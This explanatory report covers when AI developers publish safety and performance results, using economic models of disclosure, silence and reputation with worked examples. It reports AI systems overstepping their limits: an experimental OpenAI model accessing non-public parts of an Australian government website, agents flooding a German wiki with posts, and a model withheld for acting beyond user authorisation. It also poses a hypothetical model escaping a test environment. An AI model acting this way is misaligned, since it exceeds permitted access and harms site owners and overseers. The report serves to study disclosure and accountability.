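# When AI developers publish safety and performance results, and what outsiders infer from the timing

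## What developers publish, when, and how outsiders learn from it

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each model before and after release, so they know a good deal about it that outsiders don't. This includes how it scores on standard tests, which dangerous requests it will answer, and what it did wrong during training. Laws now set deadlines for publishing some of this information. Developers decide whether and when to publish the rest.

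Outsiders draw conclusions from both what developers publish and when they publish it. A safety report published on the day of a model's release makes a different impression from the same report three weeks later, and a release with no report also makes an impression. Developers know this and choose their dates with it in mind. The study of disclosure timing therefore covers both what outsiders can soundly infer from a date or a missing report and how developers behave when they expect those inferences. Economists had worked on this problem for decades before it arose in AI.

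### Who publishes what, and for whom

Most buyers decide whether to use a model partly on trust. In *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025), a mathematical model of AI release schedules, the buyer starts using a product once public opinion of it passes a certain level, called the adoption cutoff. Regulators have more power than buyers and sometimes learn about a model before the public does. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI limited an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to leave time for capability assessments, and opened it to the public only on 9 July. Rivals also watch and use what they see. When an Australian parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in October 2026 about a breach it had been slow to report, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that Anthropic would have given notice "within a matter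 of days or sooner". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) interprets this as a dig at OpenAI.

Outsiders read two kinds of published results. A performance signal is a published result about what a model can do. It usually appears in a benchmark post, a launch announcement that sets the model's scores on standard tests beside its competitors'. A safety signal is a published result about a model's dangers or safeguards. It appears mainly in a system card, a report on the tests, risks and safeguards of one model, which Google calls a "model card". According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), such cards cover known limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and the company may revise them later. OpenAI also adds to old cards. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum of 29 October 2026 to the card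 for GPT-6 Luna. A card can therefore have several publication dates, and the version available a year after launch may differ from the one buyers read on launch day.

Release notes are shorter lists of what changed from one version to the next, and they can carry either sort of signal. Incident reports describe a model doing something its developer did not want. OpenAI set up a regular process for publishing these on 16 September 2026, when it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no timetable for complicated cases, which presumably interest outsiders most.

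Developers write all of these documents about themselves, and readers often cannot check them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an outside review of one system card. The reviewers thought the card overstated how far its contents could be verified.

### Four dates

Arguments about whether a developer was late often go wrong because they mix up four different days:

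1. the day the developer learns a result;
2. the day it publishes the result;
3. the day it releases the model;
4. the first day on which outsiders could have found out for themselves.

Developers do not always publish a system card and make the model generally available together. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 with no system card, according to Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

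Outsiders usually can't find out when a developer first learned what a model could do unless the developer tells them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives unusual detail on this. It reports that staff saw early signs of strong capabilities during training, and that an early version went into internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the card appeared. What a developer learns can also lead it to withhold a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, in the words of its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised.

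The Australian breach shows how much the length of a disclosure delay depends on which dates are compared. On 18 June 2026, during internal training and testing, an experimental OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing old training activity after a separate incident. OpenAI emailed the agency's public mailbox on 10 September. The Australian prime minister told the public in late September, and OpenAI's own account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), is dated 28 September.

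Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* correctly counts the days from the breach to the email, but OpenAI knew about the breach for only about the last four of those twelve weeks. The first eight weeks point to weak monitoring and the last four to slow disclosure, and a developer could have either fault without the other. The agency heard about the breach about two weeks before the public did. OpenAI never meant to release this model, so there was no release date, and even a consistent habit of publishing safety results on release day would not have revealed the breach.

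The fourth date depends on what evidence the developer has left in public. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) wrote thousands of posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company's reason was that the episode did not amount to a security incident. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective then rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, where the evidence had been for months. They published on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

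Once a model is released, outsiders can also learn about it by paying for access and testing it themselves. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" is short for state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) describe how they accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the wrong OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro. It scored surprisingly well, and they then found that OpenAI had published no system card to check the result against. Outsiders can test only models on sale this way, so such testing would not have caught the model that got into the Medicare site.

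### What makes a release risky

For questions of timing, a release is risky when it could do serious harm and the developer cannot easily take it back. Releases often meet only one of these conditions.

Whether a developer can take a model back depends mostly on how it distributes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can refuse requests, ban users or switch the model off, but it can't do any of this to copies that others have downloaded. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model with open weights and a system card that didn't mention safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* objects that such a release can't be undone, and gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its makers eventually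 pulled it, but copies still circulate. Transformer thought V3.2 itself was probably too weak to be dangerous.

Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, but Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, under terms that limited its use to cyber defence.

The timing of a safety report matters most when a developer releases a model's weights. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can still act on a late report. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a report can do little more than inform them.

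### Type, reputation and Bayes' rule

The developers of Mythos Preview and Grok 4 may differ in how careful they are, with one careful and the other careless. Whether the dates support that conclusion is a question about probability, and answering it requires a few terms.

A developer's type is a lasting trait that outsiders cannot see, such as how careful it is about safety. Its reputation is the probability outsiders currently assign to its being careful (or, for a buyer interested in quality, to its product being good). Reputational learning happens when outsiders update that probability as signals arrive or fail to arrive. These terms date back to 1982 work by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts. *The Confidence Game* (2026) explains that uncertainty about someone's type can give that person a reason to imitate another type to build a reputation. Types can have more than one dimension.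 The paper's model separates honesty from ability, and a developer might likewise be careful but incompetent.

The updating follows Bayes' rule. Suppose outsiders think a developer careful with probability 60%. They also believe that careful developers publish safety results on release day 90% of the time, and careless ones 50% of the time. Now picture 100 developers like this one. Sixty are careful, and 54 of those publish. Forty are careless, and 20 of those publish. That makes 74 who publish, 54 of them careful, so publication raises the probability to 54/74, or 73%. Of the 26 who stay silent only 6 are careful, so silence lowers it to 6/26, or 23%. As a formula:

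P(careful | silent) = P(silent | careful) × P(careful) ÷ P(silent) = 0.10 × 0.60 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.23

Outsiders' opinion of the developer falls 37 points after silence and rises only 13 after publication. Silence moves opinion further because it is rarer in this example, not because outsiders are harsh. Weighted by how often each event happens, the two changes cancel out exactly.

If careful developers are instead silent on release day 40% of the time, perhaps because outside testers run late or a security hole needs closing first, then 24 careful developers and 20 careless ones are silent. Silence then lowers the probability that a developer is careful only to 24/44, or 55%. If careful developers were silent 50% of the time, as often as careless ones, silence would not change the estimate, and above 50% it would count in the developer's favour. The same silence can therefore support different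 conclusions, depending on how often careful developers are silent compared with careless ones.

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021 and found that nine had safety results published at or before launch. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the careful companies among them publish results for 1.4% of their models and the careless ones for 0.7%. An outsider who was 60% confident that a company was careful would become 59.8% confident after a release without results, and 75% confident after a release with them. Outsiders would therefore learn almost nothing from a missing report about how one of these companies compares with the other eight. The article also notes that the companies may have run tests and kept the results private.

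Some gaps in what developers release have more ordinary causes. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without its own system card. Mahajan and the co-author first presented this as a lapse, then added a correction after readers pointed out that "Pro" was probably the ordinary model, which did have a card, run with extra computation. They still thought the complete system should have its own tests, which is reasonable because that is the system people use. Google's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro was missing for months in 2026 because, according to The Decoder, the company was still working on its coding performance. Outsiders who took its absence as a sign of a hidden safety problem would have been guessing.

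### Habits that hold together

The example assumed the 90% and the 50%, but in reality developers choose how often to publish, knowing how outsiders will react. Game theorists model this as a signalling game. The sender has a randomly assigned type that only the sender knows. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver sees it, forms a belief about the type and acts on that belief. Here the developer is the sender, and staying silent counts as a message.

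An equilibrium is a set of habits and beliefs in which nobody would gain by changing course alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the usual conditions. The receiver's action must be the best one given the belief, the sender's message must be the best one given how the receiver will respond, and the belief must follow by Bayes' rule from what each type of sender does. If every developer always publishes on release day, the first one to stay silent has done something no type ever does, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. Outsiders may then believe almost anything about that developer, so the theorist has to add an assumption to restrict their beliefs.

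Outsiders put the chance that a developer is careful at 73% if it publishes and 23% if it stays silent. A careless developer that wanted only a good reputation, and had nothing to lose by publishing, would therefore always publish. But if all careless developers did so while careful ones still published 90% of the time, the chance that a publishing developer was careful would fall to 57%, and silence would prove that a developer was careful. Careless developers would then prefer silence, and their behavior would keep shifting until something held it steady. For example, half of them might have results so bad that publishing would hurt them more than silence does. That could keep their publication rate at 50%, which would otherwise be an arbitrary assumption.

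### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models are good for this sort of checking because they show which habits and beliefs can exist together and which plausible arguments fail once the other side responds. They cannot show that any actual company behaves like the one in the model, or how often companies do.

In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the private information that participants can disclose or withhold, and so knows the truth, unlike anyone outside an AI company. The experimenter can therefore measure how far people's inferences from silence depart from Bayes' rule. But the participants play a simplified game for small sums, and professional buyers or regulators may well interpret silence better.

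Studies of other industries cover situations where real money is at stake, and their records can run for decades. However, their data leave out bad news that was never released. How far their findings apply to AI also depends on whether the other industry's reporting habits resemble those of AI developers, whose own are only a few years old.

The record of AI developers is the most direct evidence, but also the thinnest. It covers few companies over a short time, and outsiders usually have only a developer's word for when it learned something. Most importantly, nobody has an independent list of which developers are careful. Outsiders can count silences, as SemiAnalysis did, but they can't sort them into the two groups the calculation needs, so they have to estimate the equivalents of the 90% and the 50% by other means.

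Legal texts specify what a developer must publish and by what date, but outsiders need other kinds of evidence to judge whether anyone enforces the deadline and whether a document published on time is candid.

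## Models of silence and delay

In the worked example above, silence damaged a developer's reputation because careless developers kept silent more often than careful ones. A much stronger result, and the oldest formal one about silence, is that under certain assumptions nobody can gain by hiding a result. Later theorists often drop one of these assumptions and work out what outsiders can then infer from silence or delay.

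This section compares the models using the example of a developer that is about to release an AI system. The developer has run one safety test on the system, scored from 0 (very dangerous) to 100 (very safe), and the result was 20. Outsiders don't know the result and think every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The developer wants their estimate to be as high as possible, because buyers and regulators will act on it.

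### Unraveling

Suppose outsiders know that every developer has a score, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If all developers stayed silent, outsiders would estimate each score at the average, 50. Developers with scores above 50 would then publish. Those still silent would have scores between 0 and 50, so outsiders would lower their estimate to 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 would then benefit from publishing, the estimate for the rest would fall to 12.5, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 had no reason to publish. Economists call this unraveling. Even a developer with a score of 20 would publish, because outsiders would otherwise assume its score was lower.

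Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the label is blank, they assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". They take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Grossman showed that buyers can draw these inferences even when the seller is a monopolist who will never see them again, a case he chose because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people.

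Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result with averages. His salesman may report or conceal data about a product but can't falsify it. Since the salesman could always report everything, he chooses only reports that leave the buyer's opinion of the product at least as high as the full data would justify. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, and since the buyer's opinion is also never too low, it can't ever be too high. The salesman therefore ends up revealing everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom had to rule out an alternative in which the buyer resolves to ignore all reports and the salesman makes no informative ones. It fails because a buyer who would in fact listen to a precise report can't keep that resolution.

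### What unraveling needs

Grossman's argument applies to claims that anyone can easily check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond, but not to a promise that the product will make the buyer happy. A safety score falls between the two. Outsiders can rerun some tests on a released model, but they can't check everything in its system card, as the outside reviewers of Anthropic's card complained.

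The prediction that every developer will publish also depends on publishing being free. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) modelled what happens when it isn't, for instance because rivals learn from what a firm publishes. If publishing costs the equivalent of 5 points, a developer with a score of 10 gets 5 whether or not it publishes. Publishing leaves it with its score minus the cost, and staying silent gives it the average of the silent developers, whose scores run from 0 to 10. Developers below 10 therefore stay silent. A developer with a score of 20 would still publish unless the cost were above 10 points. For safety results the cost may be large, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a system can help other people do the same.

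Readers must also be able to absorb everything disclosed. In Milgrom's version where the buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports only the most favourable items. If a developer has five scores, 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and readers can absorb two, it reports the 90 and the 80, and sceptical readers conclude only that none of the other three is above 80. Even a developer that publishes a card as long as the one for Mythos Preview can largely determine what most readers learn by choosing what goes in the launch post.

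Unraveling further depends on outsiders actually drawing the harsh conclusion from a blank label, and laboratory experiments have tested whether people do.

Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can check the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". This is the assumption that fits AI worst, and Milgrom pointed it out himself. He suggested dropping it by letting the number of facts the salesman holds vary at random, unseen by the buyer, but he did not develop the idea.

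### When outsiders can't tell whether there is a result

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models a manager who may or may not have learned something and who can't prove having learned nothing. Jung and Kwon developed the model in 1988. Because silence might have an innocent explanation, investors can no longer treat it as the worst possible news, so some managers who do hold information withhold it. Teachers at Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt".

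How much benefit there is can be calculated. Let p be the probability that a developer holds a score, and let T be outsiders' estimate of a silent developer. A developer publishes if its score is above T and keeps quiet if it is below, so T is also the disclosure threshold. The silent developers are then a mixture:

- developers with no score, a fraction 1 − p of all developers, whose models would average 50 if someone tested them;
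- developers hiding a score below T, a fraction p × T/100 of all developers, whose scores average T/2.

Outsiders who reason correctly set T equal to the average of the mixture:

T = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × T/100]

Multiplying out gives pT² + 200(1 − p)T − 10,000(1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution of this quadratic is

T = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

By the same algebra, the share of all developers who stay silent is √(1 − p).

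| Chance that a developer holds a score | Disclosure threshold | Share of developers silent | Share of silent developers hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

No other threshold is stable. For example, if p = 50% and developers withheld every score up to 60, outsiders would estimate a silent developer's score at 42.5, so a developer that scored 50 would do better to publish.

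The threshold falls slowly to zero as p approaches 100%, which brings unraveling back. Even when outsiders are 99% sure that a developer has a score, and nine in ten silent developers are hiding one, a developer still benefits from hiding a score of 8. The remaining one in ten have no score but would be expected to score 50, which raises outsiders' estimate for all silent developers.

The developer with a result of 20 therefore hides it before the release if outsiders think there is a 50% or 90% chance that it has a result, and publishes if they think the chance is 99%. At 90%, it gains only four points by hiding. It has more reason to publish if something persuades outsiders that the test took place, such as a named outside tester or the developer's habit of running the test on every model. Outsiders are far less certain about the nine Chinese companies that published safety results for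 9 of 857 models, since they do not know how many of the other models the companies tested.

The passage of time has the same effect as a rise in p, the chance that the developer has a score. If a developer has a 90% chance of obtaining a score in each of two years, the chance that it has one by the end of the second year is 99%. Outsiders value a silent developer at 24 in the first year and 9 in the second, so a developer with a score of 20 hides it for a year and then publishes. Bad results therefore come out later than good ones, but outsiders have no reason to mark down a 20 for being late, because once they can verify the score they can infer nothing more from the date.

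Dye assumes that whether a manager learns something is a matter of luck, unrelated to what there is to learn. This assumption is too favorable to AI developers, because a developer that expects a bad score can decide not to run the test, and then it is silent without hiding anything. Silent developers with no score would then include many whose models would have scored badly, and outsiders who assumed an average score of 50 for them would be too generous.

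### Why a later result can look better

Real developers run dozens of tests, and outsiders don't know which ones have produced results. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Not only what but also when*, modeled a manager who may learn two facts about a firm over two periods. In each period the manager has the same chance of learning any fact still unknown, and can publish either fact, both or neither. Investors can verify whatever the manager publishes but can't see when the manager learned it. The manager cares about the share price in both periods.

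In the model, if the manager publishes only one of the two facts, the final share price is at least as high when that fact comes out in the second period as when it comes out in the first, and strictly higher when the fact is good enough. This is surprising, because one would expect investors to reward early publication as a sign that the manager isn't hiding anything.

The date of a published result can help outsiders judge whether a developer is hiding another one. Suppose a developer has a cyber test and a biology test, and publishes a cyber score of 80 but nothing about biology. If it published the cyber score in January, outsiders looking back in June know only that it may be hiding a biology score, which it could have obtained at any time. If it published the cyber score in June, they also know that it published nothing in January. They can therefore rule out the case in which it had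 a fairly good biology score in January but no cyber score yet, because it would have published the biology score then.

Ruling out the better hidden scores raises outsiders' estimate of a silent developer's score, because every hidden score is below that estimate. A developer with a higher score would publish. Suppose 100 developers each have a 50% chance of holding a biology score. Fifty have no score and would average 50 if tested, and 21 hide scores that average 21, so outsiders estimate an average of 41.4 for the 71 silent developers. If the later date lets outsiders rule out three of the 21, with hidden scores between 30 and 41, the estimate for the remaining 68 rises to 41.7. The effect in this example is tiny, and the theorem establishes only its direction.

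In the model by Guttman and colleagues, the effect of disclosure dates on the price depends on two assumptions, that the manager may hold a second fact and that investors can't see when the manager learns things. If the manager publishes both facts, or there was only ever one, the dates make no difference to the price. If investors could see results arriving, they would know the manager held them, and unraveling would start again. Guttman and colleagues also assume that when a manager learns a fact is unrelated to how good it is. That assumption can easily fail in AI testing, because an alarming result tends to lead to more tests.

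If a better second fact arrives, a manager who has waited can publish that one alone and never mention the first. If nothing better arrives, the manager can publish the first fact late, and investors will read it slightly more favorably than if it had come out early. Waiting lowers the share price in the meantime, but managers still hold back some facts that they would publish if there were no second period. Those who need a high share price soon, because they are about to issue shares or face a takeover, hold back less.

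Under this model, the developer that scored 20 would stay silent through the release and hope to publish a better result from another test. A launch or funding round makes current opinion matter more, so it leads developers to publish some results early, but these are more likely to be middling scores than a 20.

### Publishing early to protect later silence

In those models the truth stays the same while the manager decides when to reveal it, but the safety of a developer's AI system can change with every update. *Voluntary Disclosure with Evolving News* (Aghamolla and An, 2019) describes a firm whose underlying profitability drifts between two periods. The manager always knows the current figure and can publish it at a cost. Between the periods, investors see the firm's dividend, which roughly indicates its profitability.

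Aghamolla and An found that a manager whose figure is exactly at the disclosure threshold publishes in the first period even though silence would have given a higher price. The manager accepts the lower price because publishing makes silence in the second period less damaging. If profitability has since fallen, a manager who published can stay silent, and investors, starting from the earlier figure, will suspect only a modest decline. If the manager published nothing in the first period, investors group the firm with every other firm that withheld information. A good dividend only partly offsets this, since investors reason that a manager with excellent private news would have published it. Firms that publish in the first period are also less likely to publish in the second.

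*Disclosing a Random Walk* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without a publication cost. In the model, the firm's value changes at random every period, and the manager learns it only some of the time, as in Dye's setup. The manager sometimes publishes news that lowers the market's opinion of the firm, to reduce the market's uncertainty later.

The earlier numbers show roughly when early publication is worthwhile. With a 90% chance of holding a score each year, outsiders credit a silent developer with 24 in the first year and, if safety hardly changes, with about 9 in a second year of silence. A developer with a score of 23 loses one point by publishing now. Suppose its next model scores 15. If it published the 23, it can stay silent, and outsiders may credit it with, say, 20. If it was silent in the first year, it must publish the 15 or accept about 9. Publishing early therefore gains it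 five points in the second year, which is worthwhile if the chance of such a decline is more than one in five. The developer with a score of 20 loses four points by publishing now, so the same decline would have to be very likely. Developers therefore publish a mildly disappointing safety result before the release but probably not a really bad one.

Guttman and colleagues and *Disclosing a Random Walk* make opposite predictions about managers who care more about the near term, and outsiders could check them. In the model of Guttman and colleagues, such a manager publishes more in the first period, because staying silent means giving up some of outsiders' current good opinion. The two-period version of *Disclosing a Random Walk* predicts that the manager sets a higher threshold in the first period and so publishes less, because there it is publishing that gives up current opinion. A developer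 about to raise money should therefore be unusually open if the first model fits and unusually quiet if the second does. Guttman and colleagues assume that the truth being disclosed is fixed, which better describes a finished AI model whose weights won't change. *Disclosing a Random Walk* assumes that it drifts, which seems closer for a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks, or for a developer's general standard of care.

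### Waiting for shared bad news

In the models so far, the developer chooses when to publish without regard to events elsewhere in the industry. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, describes a model in which public news about market conditions will arrive and is related to the firm's own private news. Investors again don't know whether the manager has learned anything.

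Publication can't be undone, so a manager who publishes before the public news loses the option to stay silent. The news may be so good that investors would have valued the silent firm more highly than its own figure justifies. If the news is bad, the manager can still publish afterwards. Even managers with fairly good figures may therefore wait, which can produce a blackout, a period before the public news when firms publish nothing voluntarily. Bad public news then triggers immediate disclosures, while good public news doesn't. Acharya offers this as an explanation for why earnings warnings cluster within an industry.

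Suppose a developer has an unpublished result worth 20, while outsiders value a silent developer at 24. A rival then reports that its model escaped from a test environment. Outsiders become more pessimistic about all such models and lower their valuation of a silent developer to 15. The result is now worth more than silence, so the developer publishes it the same week. If an encouraging government evaluation of similar models had come out instead, the value of silence might have risen to 30, giving the developer more reason to keep quiet.

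*Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) gives a different reason why people wait for bad news. Each agent in the model runs a project that may never pay off and decides when to abandon it. Better agents run better projects and persist longer, so outsiders take giving up as a sign of low ability. Then a shock hits the whole industry and forces a fraction of the agents to stop, whatever their ability. Outsiders can't see who was forced, so agents with poor projects that the shock didn't affect stop at the same time and appear to have been forced too.

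For reasonable parameter values, a shock that forces 1% of projects to close leads to the closure of 10%, so about nine closures in ten are voluntary. Agents who expect a shock also keep failing projects going while they wait for it. Good agents then have to persist longer to distinguish themselves, and the industry fills with projects that the paper calls "living dead". The shock needn't be bad news overall. The fall in the price of polysilicon from $475 a kilogram in 2008 to under $40 in 2011 was good for most makers of solar panels, but it ruined those who had bet on other materials, and outsiders couldn't easily tell which closures it had caused.

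In this model, outsiders see only that someone stopped. It therefore fits a developer that shelves or withdraws an AI model better than one that publishes a score, because anyone who can verify a score of 20 knows what it is. Under this model, the developer with the 20 keeps its release on schedule until an event forces some careful developers to pull back too, such as the discovery of a security hole in software they all use. It then drops the release and cites the hole as the reason. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but it gave a reason specific to that AI model rather than a shared one that would have let it blend in.

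Both models predict a burst of announcements after bad public news, but outsiders should interpret it in opposite ways. In Acharya's model, the developers who announce are truthfully reporting results that are better than outsiders now fear. In the model of Grenadier and colleagues, those who newly announce are mostly weak developers using the bad news as cover. Outsiders can tell the two cases apart by whether the announcements include checkable figures. A developer that publishes its score after a rival's accident fits Acharya's model, while one that only cites "industry-wide concerns" may be trying to blend in with the others.

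### A habit of silence

A developer can also prepare for a bad result before it has one. In the threshold table, a fall in p from 90% to 50% raised the value of silence from 24 to 41. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, studied senders who try to change other people's beliefs in this way. They conceal good news along with bad, or conceal some good news and release some bad news, so that people become less sceptical about their other silences. Grubb's examples are Google, which declined to give stock analysts quarterly earnings guidance, and Tony Blair, who as British prime minister wouldn't discuss his son's vaccine record during the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

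Staying silent about good results hurts a developer at first. A developer with a score of 80 that says nothing while p is 90% gives up 56 points. Even if this one silence convinced outsiders that p was 50%, hiding each later bad result would gain the developer only 17 points more than before, so it would need to hide at least four to come out ahead. Withholding good results makes more sense for a developer that expects many releases and many bad results, or one whose good results are only modestly good.

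If a developer already has a habit of not publishing its results, outsiders learn little from its silence about a score of 20, because it would also have said nothing about an 80. A developer without that habit can't get the same benefit by going silent at its first bad result, because outsiders have no earlier silence to compare it with.

Aghamolla and An's model implies that a firm expecting bad results should be open now so that later silence does less harm. Grubb's advice to such a firm is almost the reverse. Beyer and Dye (2012), as Aghamolla and An describe their model, also favour openness, since a manager may release bad news to gain a reputation for being forthcoming. The two sides differ in what outsiders are learning. If outsiders are unsure whether a developer has anything to report, its past silences help it by suggesting that it is usually silent. If they are unsure about its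 current standard of safety, an old published score gives them a starting point, and the next silence does less harm.

### Liability that makes silence good news

In all these models, outsiders look mainly for good news and think less of a developer that publishes none. Legal penalties for hiding bad news can change what they look for. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a firm that alternates between a good state and a bad one, which only its manager can see. Publishing good news costs money, while publishing bad news is free. But while the firm is in the bad state, the public may find out at any time, and a manager who has concealed it then faces a penalty. Marinovic and Varas give the examples of GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed to pay $3 billion for, among other things, withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia, and Toyota, which paid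 $1.2 billion over its handling of cars that accelerated unintentionally. If outsiders have a 10% chance each month of discovering a problem, and discovery would cost $50 million, hiding it costs an average of $5 million a month.

Let q be the probability outsiders assign to the good state. During silence it changes at the rate

κ(q̄ − q) + (μ + b − g) × q(1 − q)

In the first term, q drifts back towards its long-run average q̄ at speed κ, because the firm's state can change without any announcement. The second term is the effect of silence. The public discovers a bad state at rate μ, a manager in the bad state discloses it at rate b, and a manager in the good state announces it at rate g. If μ + b is larger than g, silence raises the firm's reputation.

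For example, suppose q is 60% and the first term is left out. If outsiders discover problems at a rate of 5% a month, managers in trouble disclose them at 10%, and managers in the good state announce it at 2%, a month of silence raises q by about 3 points. If managers in the good state instead announce it at 30%, a month of silence lowers q by nearly 4 points.

In this model, firms can't fake good news, but any firm can stay silent. There can be no date on which a firm in the bad state is certain to disclose it. If there were, silence on that date would prove that a firm was in the good state, its share price would jump, and a firm in the bad state would stay silent to benefit from the jump. Instead, the price falls to a certain level, and from then on a firm in the bad state discloses at a rate just high enough to hold the price steady for as long as the silence lasts. Firms in the good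 state also publish less, because outsiders now treat silence as evidence of the good state. They pay to publish only when the market badly undervalues them.

Marinovic and Varas also consider a whistle-blower who chooses whether to investigate in return for a reward. Some concealment then persists however large the penalty, because if nobody concealed anything, the whistle-blower would have no reason to investigate and concealment would become safe. In another version, the asset has a fixed life, like a patented drug, and firms delay bad news until shortly before the end of that life, then release it in a cluster. AI models also have limited lives, often under two years, so this version suggests that developers would release unfavorable safety findings about a model near its retirement date.

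Whether the developer that scored 20 discloses its score before the release therefore depends partly on chance. If it stays silent, outsiders judge it more favorably, because developers with good scores are silent too.

More liability doesn't always produce more disclosure. In Dye's 2017 model, sellers who hide bad news must compensate buyers who overpaid. Buyers who expect compensation are less wary of silent sellers and pay them more, which makes silence more attractive. In the table's first row, where p is 50%, making the seller repay half the overpayment raises the disclosure threshold from 41 to 45. Fines paid to a government wouldn't have this effect, because they don't compensate buyers. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024) found that the effect can disappear if managers also lose reputation by concealing. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) models private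 news that arrives at random times between two compulsory reports. It finds a middle range of damages in which an increase makes managers switch from selective to full disclosure.

A month of silence before a release lowers a developer's reputation in Dye's 1985 model, barely affects that of a habitually reticent developer in Grubb's, and can raise it in the model of Marinovic and Varas. Following Marinovic and Varas, one can choose among the three by asking what outsiders would have expected to hear by now. Developers announce good benchmark scores quickly, so outsiders take missing performance results as a bad sign. A month without an incident report is mildly reassuring if a concealed incident would be likely to come to light and would damage the developer when it did. If nobody is looking for incidents, as with the experimental OpenAI model that got into the Australian government's website,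 outsiders can infer almost nothing from silence about them.

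## Models of reputation when bad news can be hidden

In the models of silence and delay, the developer couldn't choose how safe its AI system was. The safety score was either fixed or changed at random, so hiding a bad result misled outsiders but didn't affect how safe the system was. In reality, a developer decides how much to spend on safety. Fear of bad news is one reason to spend, and that reason is weaker if the developer can hide the news.

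### How the threat of bad news pays for quality

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a firm that chooses how much to invest in a product whose quality buyers can't observe. Quality can change only when a shock arrives, such as a new technology that makes the old product obsolete. Shocks come at random, λ times a year on average. After a shock, quality is high if the firm was investing fully when it arrived and low if the firm was investing nothing. In one version of the model, a low-quality product generates bad news at random, μ times a year on average, and a high-quality product generates none.

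Suppose an AI developer earns 1 (say, $1 billion) a year when outsiders are certain that its systems are safe, and 0.6 when they think the probability is 60%. Full safety work costs c = 0.2 a year. Shocks arrive every two years on average (λ = 0.5). While its systems are unsafe, the developer suffers a public scandal every two and a half years on average (μ = 0.4). It discounts future profits at r = 5% a year.

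Outsiders can't see the safety spending, so it doesn't immediately raise the developer's reputation. It raises the chance that the next shock leaves the developer with safe systems, which cause no scandals until the shock after that. If D is the extra value of having safe systems rather than unsafe ones, a year of full investment is worth λ × D on average, and the developer invests if that exceeds c.

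D is large when a scandal would do the firm serious damage. In this version of the model, a scandal proves that quality is low, so reputation drops to zero. If outsiders also expect a disgraced firm to stop investing, its reputation stays at zero even if it secretly improves. The firm then has no reason to improve, which makes the outsiders' expectation correct. Economists call this a reputation trap. Firms with a high reputation have the most to lose by falling into it, so firms invest when their reputation is above some cutoff and stop when it is below.

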